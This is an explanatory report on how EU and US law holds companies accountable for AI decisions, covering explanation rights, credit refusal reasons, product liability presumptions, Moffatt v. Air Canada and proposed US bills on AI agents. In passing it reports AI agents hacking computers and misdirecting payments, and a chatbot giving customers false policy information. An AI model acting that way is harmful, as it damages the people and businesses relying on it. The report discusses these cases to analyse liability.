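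The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office order a company to explain its system and to retain data and documents. This power covers the systems the office supervises, which include those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a company refuses to submit to an investigation, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. But an order to retain data can't bring back logs the company has already deleted.

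### A phone contract for €10 a month

Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people a right to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions (Article 15(1)(h)). The leading judgment on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good, which did not explain the refusal. The agency withheld further information as a trade secret.

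An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should give CK her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores calculated in the same way, so that she could check the agency's explanation.

The Court of Justice held instead that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. By this standard, a full record of a neural network's computation would not count as an explanation either.

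The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could rerun its model with a higher income and then tell the applicant, for example, that €200 more a month would have led to approval. This is still a partial explanation, because a change of address might have had the same effect and the lender chooses which change to mention.

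The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds right. The "equal weighting" explanation was easy to understand but didn't fit the result. A language model's account of its own decision could easily have the same fault, so a company that sends such an account to a customer without testing it takes a legal risk.

A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judgment rejects an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

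The right belongs only to individuals, so a small supplier that trades as a company can't use it when an agent blocks its payment. It also applies only to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. However, a company can't easily avoid it by having an employee pass on the computer's answer, because the court held in *SCHUFA* in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

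### A right that may not work yet

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The affected person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a refused loan, this could mean learning that the system produced a score, that a loan officer gave it a lot of weight, and that the applicant's debts were the main reason. The bank wouldn't have to explain why the system weighted debts so heavily.

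It is unclear whether anyone can currently use this right. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. The Omnibus postpones only three sections of Chapter III, so it does not change the date for Article 86, which is in another chapter.

But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, and Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. Also, under the Omnibus, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. The most likely reading is therefore that Article 86 is formally in force but has little effect before December 2027. A court could disagree, since the legislators could have postponed Article 86 but didn't.

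### The main reason for refusing a loan

American law has required lenders to explain refusals for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

The rule still leaves lenders a choice of method. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways to find the principal reasons from a scoring system. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and another with all applicants. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors:

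| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on income (15 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on payment history (25 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender could lawfully give either as the main reason in the letter, although each would lead the applicant to fix a different problem. A neural network may not assign separate points to each factor, so the lender first has to choose an attribution method, and these methods can also give different results.

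The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that enforces these rules, said in 2022 guidance that they apply equally to complex algorithms, and that a lender can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the true one. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents on various subjects in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and the regulation, and neither has an exception for algorithms.

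### Frozen pipes

The rules on reasons help people contest a decision, but someone who wants compensation for an injury or a damaged house usually has to prove what caused it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes this easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defect even if they were not careless. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 help when the evidence is hard to get or understand.

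Suppose a family buys an AI heating controller in 2027. While they are away in January 2028, it lets the house cool to 6°C during a frost. A pipe in an outside wall bursts, and the repairs cost €18,000. Nobody knows why the controller set that temperature.

The family first have to present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The temperature history in the controller's app and a plumber's report would probably be enough. Under Article 9, the court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, test results and complaints from other customers. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over only the model weights might not comply.

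If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the controller was defective. It must also presume that the defect caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect, and burst pipes are typical of a heating failure in a frost.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer hands over everything and no expert can explain the 6°C. Article 10(4) then requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold. Proving the point must be excessively difficult for the family, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and the family must show that the point is at least likely. The directive's recitals, which help courts interpret it, give the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

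The family could use statistics to show that a causal link is likely. Suppose that pipes burst that week in 60 of 4,000 houses with the controller, but in only 15 of 4,000 similar houses with ordinary thermostats. The share of bursts in the first group that would not have happened with an ordinary thermostat is roughly

(60 − 15) / 60 = 75 per cent

So the controller probably caused this burst, if the houses are comparable. The fourfold increase in risk may also be evidence of a defect, since people can expect a heating controller not to make burst pipes so much more likely. National courts will have to decide how strong such evidence needs to be.

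The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If it kept enough records to replay that night, it might show that the controller would have kept the house at 12°C if somebody hadn't left a window open. The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. Being unable to explain the network shouldn't be enough for this defence, because cold-weather tests might have revealed the defect anyway.

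The directive also gives companies a reason to build logging into their products. A court must presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the recitals include products that lack the legally required means of logging. But the Omnibus has postponed the main logging requirement for high-risk AI. A claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, while the AI Act lets a company delete its logs after six months in many cases. If the company has lawfully deleted them, it has no logs to disclose, and the claimant would probably have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

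American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. According to the Observer piece, a Florida judge allowed product liability claims about the design of Character Technologies' chatbot app to proceed in 2025, but the parties settled in January 2026, before an appeal, so the case set no precedent.

### Who pays for the missing €40,000?

The directive wouldn't help the purchasing company. It covers only people, not companies, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Money sent to the wrong account is a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover.

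A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap. It dealt with claims based on fault, and under certain conditions a court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. A victim who showed that a company had neglected a relevant duty of care would not always have had to show how that neglect led to the output. The directive could have covered financial losses and claims by companies where national law allows them. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

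The purchasing company can rely only on national law and its contract with the model's seller, and the contract may not help. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

### The airline and its chatbot

Sometimes a company is responsible for an output whatever caused it. In 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline then refused the refund because its policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow retroactive claims.

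When Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

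Nobody had to explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and there was no doubt whose chatbot it was. The small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that they could easily adopt it.

American law already has similar rules for agents. Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. In nearly every state, a contract that a company's software agreed to can bind the company even if no person reviewed it. So if a company's purchasing software orders 500 printers for no reason that anyone can find, the company probably has to pay for them.

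California has made part of this idea law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 still lets defendants dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame somebody else. Suppose a supplier sues the purchasing company for negligence over a misdirected payment. The company can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that such an error was unforeseeable. The supplier may then need much the same evidence as before about tests, earlier errors and missing checks.

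### A bill about hacking

Preventing defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy doesn't help much if the offence requires intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright notes that this is hard to apply to a company that did not know its agent was breaking into a computer.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of existing law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also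 sue to stop them.

The bill therefore focuses on what people knew rather than on the agent's reasons. In a case like Hugging Face, a prosecutor would want to know who had seen the warnings in June and what they did about them, and wouldn't need an attribution graph. The phrase "had reason to know" matters because a law that punished only actual knowledge would reward companies for not testing their agents. The bill would still leave room for dispute about which safeguards are reasonable.

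The proposal is not law. Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced it, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed. Its prospects are uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that pays the wrong supplier.

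### What each rule needs

The rules differ mainly in how much explanation they require, but all require at least a trace that leads to someone accountable.

| Rule | Trace | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), from December 2027 at the earliest | Helps to create one, within a single system | None |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | To the company that decided, and the data it used | The procedure and principles actually applied |
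| AI Act, Article 86, start date unclear | To the deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit rules | To the lender | The specific principal reasons |
| Product Liability Directive, new products after 9 December 2026 | To the manufacturer or another firm in the supply chain | None if a presumption applies |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | To the company that runs the chatbot | None |
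| California's AB 316 | To whoever developed, modified or used the system | None from the model, but the claimant may still have to prove cause and carelessness |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill | To the operator or developer | What people knew and which safeguards they had |

No rule in the table requires anyone to explain how a neural network works internally. For the four tasks of accountability, the law mostly requires either reasons that a person can use or no reasons at all. A company that can't explain its model can therefore still be held legally accountable, and in product liability cases its inability to explain may help the claimant.

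### Nobody to sue

These rules let a court presume a defect or a cause, but none lets it presume who ran an agent. The Product Liability Directive comes closest. If a victim can't find out who made a product, they can ask the shop that sold it, and the shop can become liable if it doesn't identify the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month. But the owner of a website attacked by an agent has no shop to ask. The directive also allows countries to use compensation funds for victims who have nobody to claim from, but doesn't require them to set one up.

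American courts often let a victim sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand records from companies that may know who the defendant is. RubyGems might have used this to get records from an internet provider or a server's host. It works only if one of these companies has kept useful records and a court can compel it to hand them over. The court may be unable to do so if the server is abroad, and the records may not identify an operator who paid with a stolen card.

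Two proposals in the US Congress are meant to make the operators of AI agents identifiable before an incident occurs. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to develop standards for finding the agents on an organisation's network, verifying who built them and cutting off their access, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. Senator Mark Warner introduced the second proposal, the AI AGENT Act, in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). CyberScoop reports that it would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity.

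Both would help most with agents from companies that follow the rules. A hospital, for example, could find out which supplier had brought an agent into its network. Neither would identify a person who ignores the rules and runs an open-weight model on a rented computer. The victim of that person's agent could have complete logs of the attack and a convincing explanation of how it worked, but would still have to turn to an insurer for compensation.
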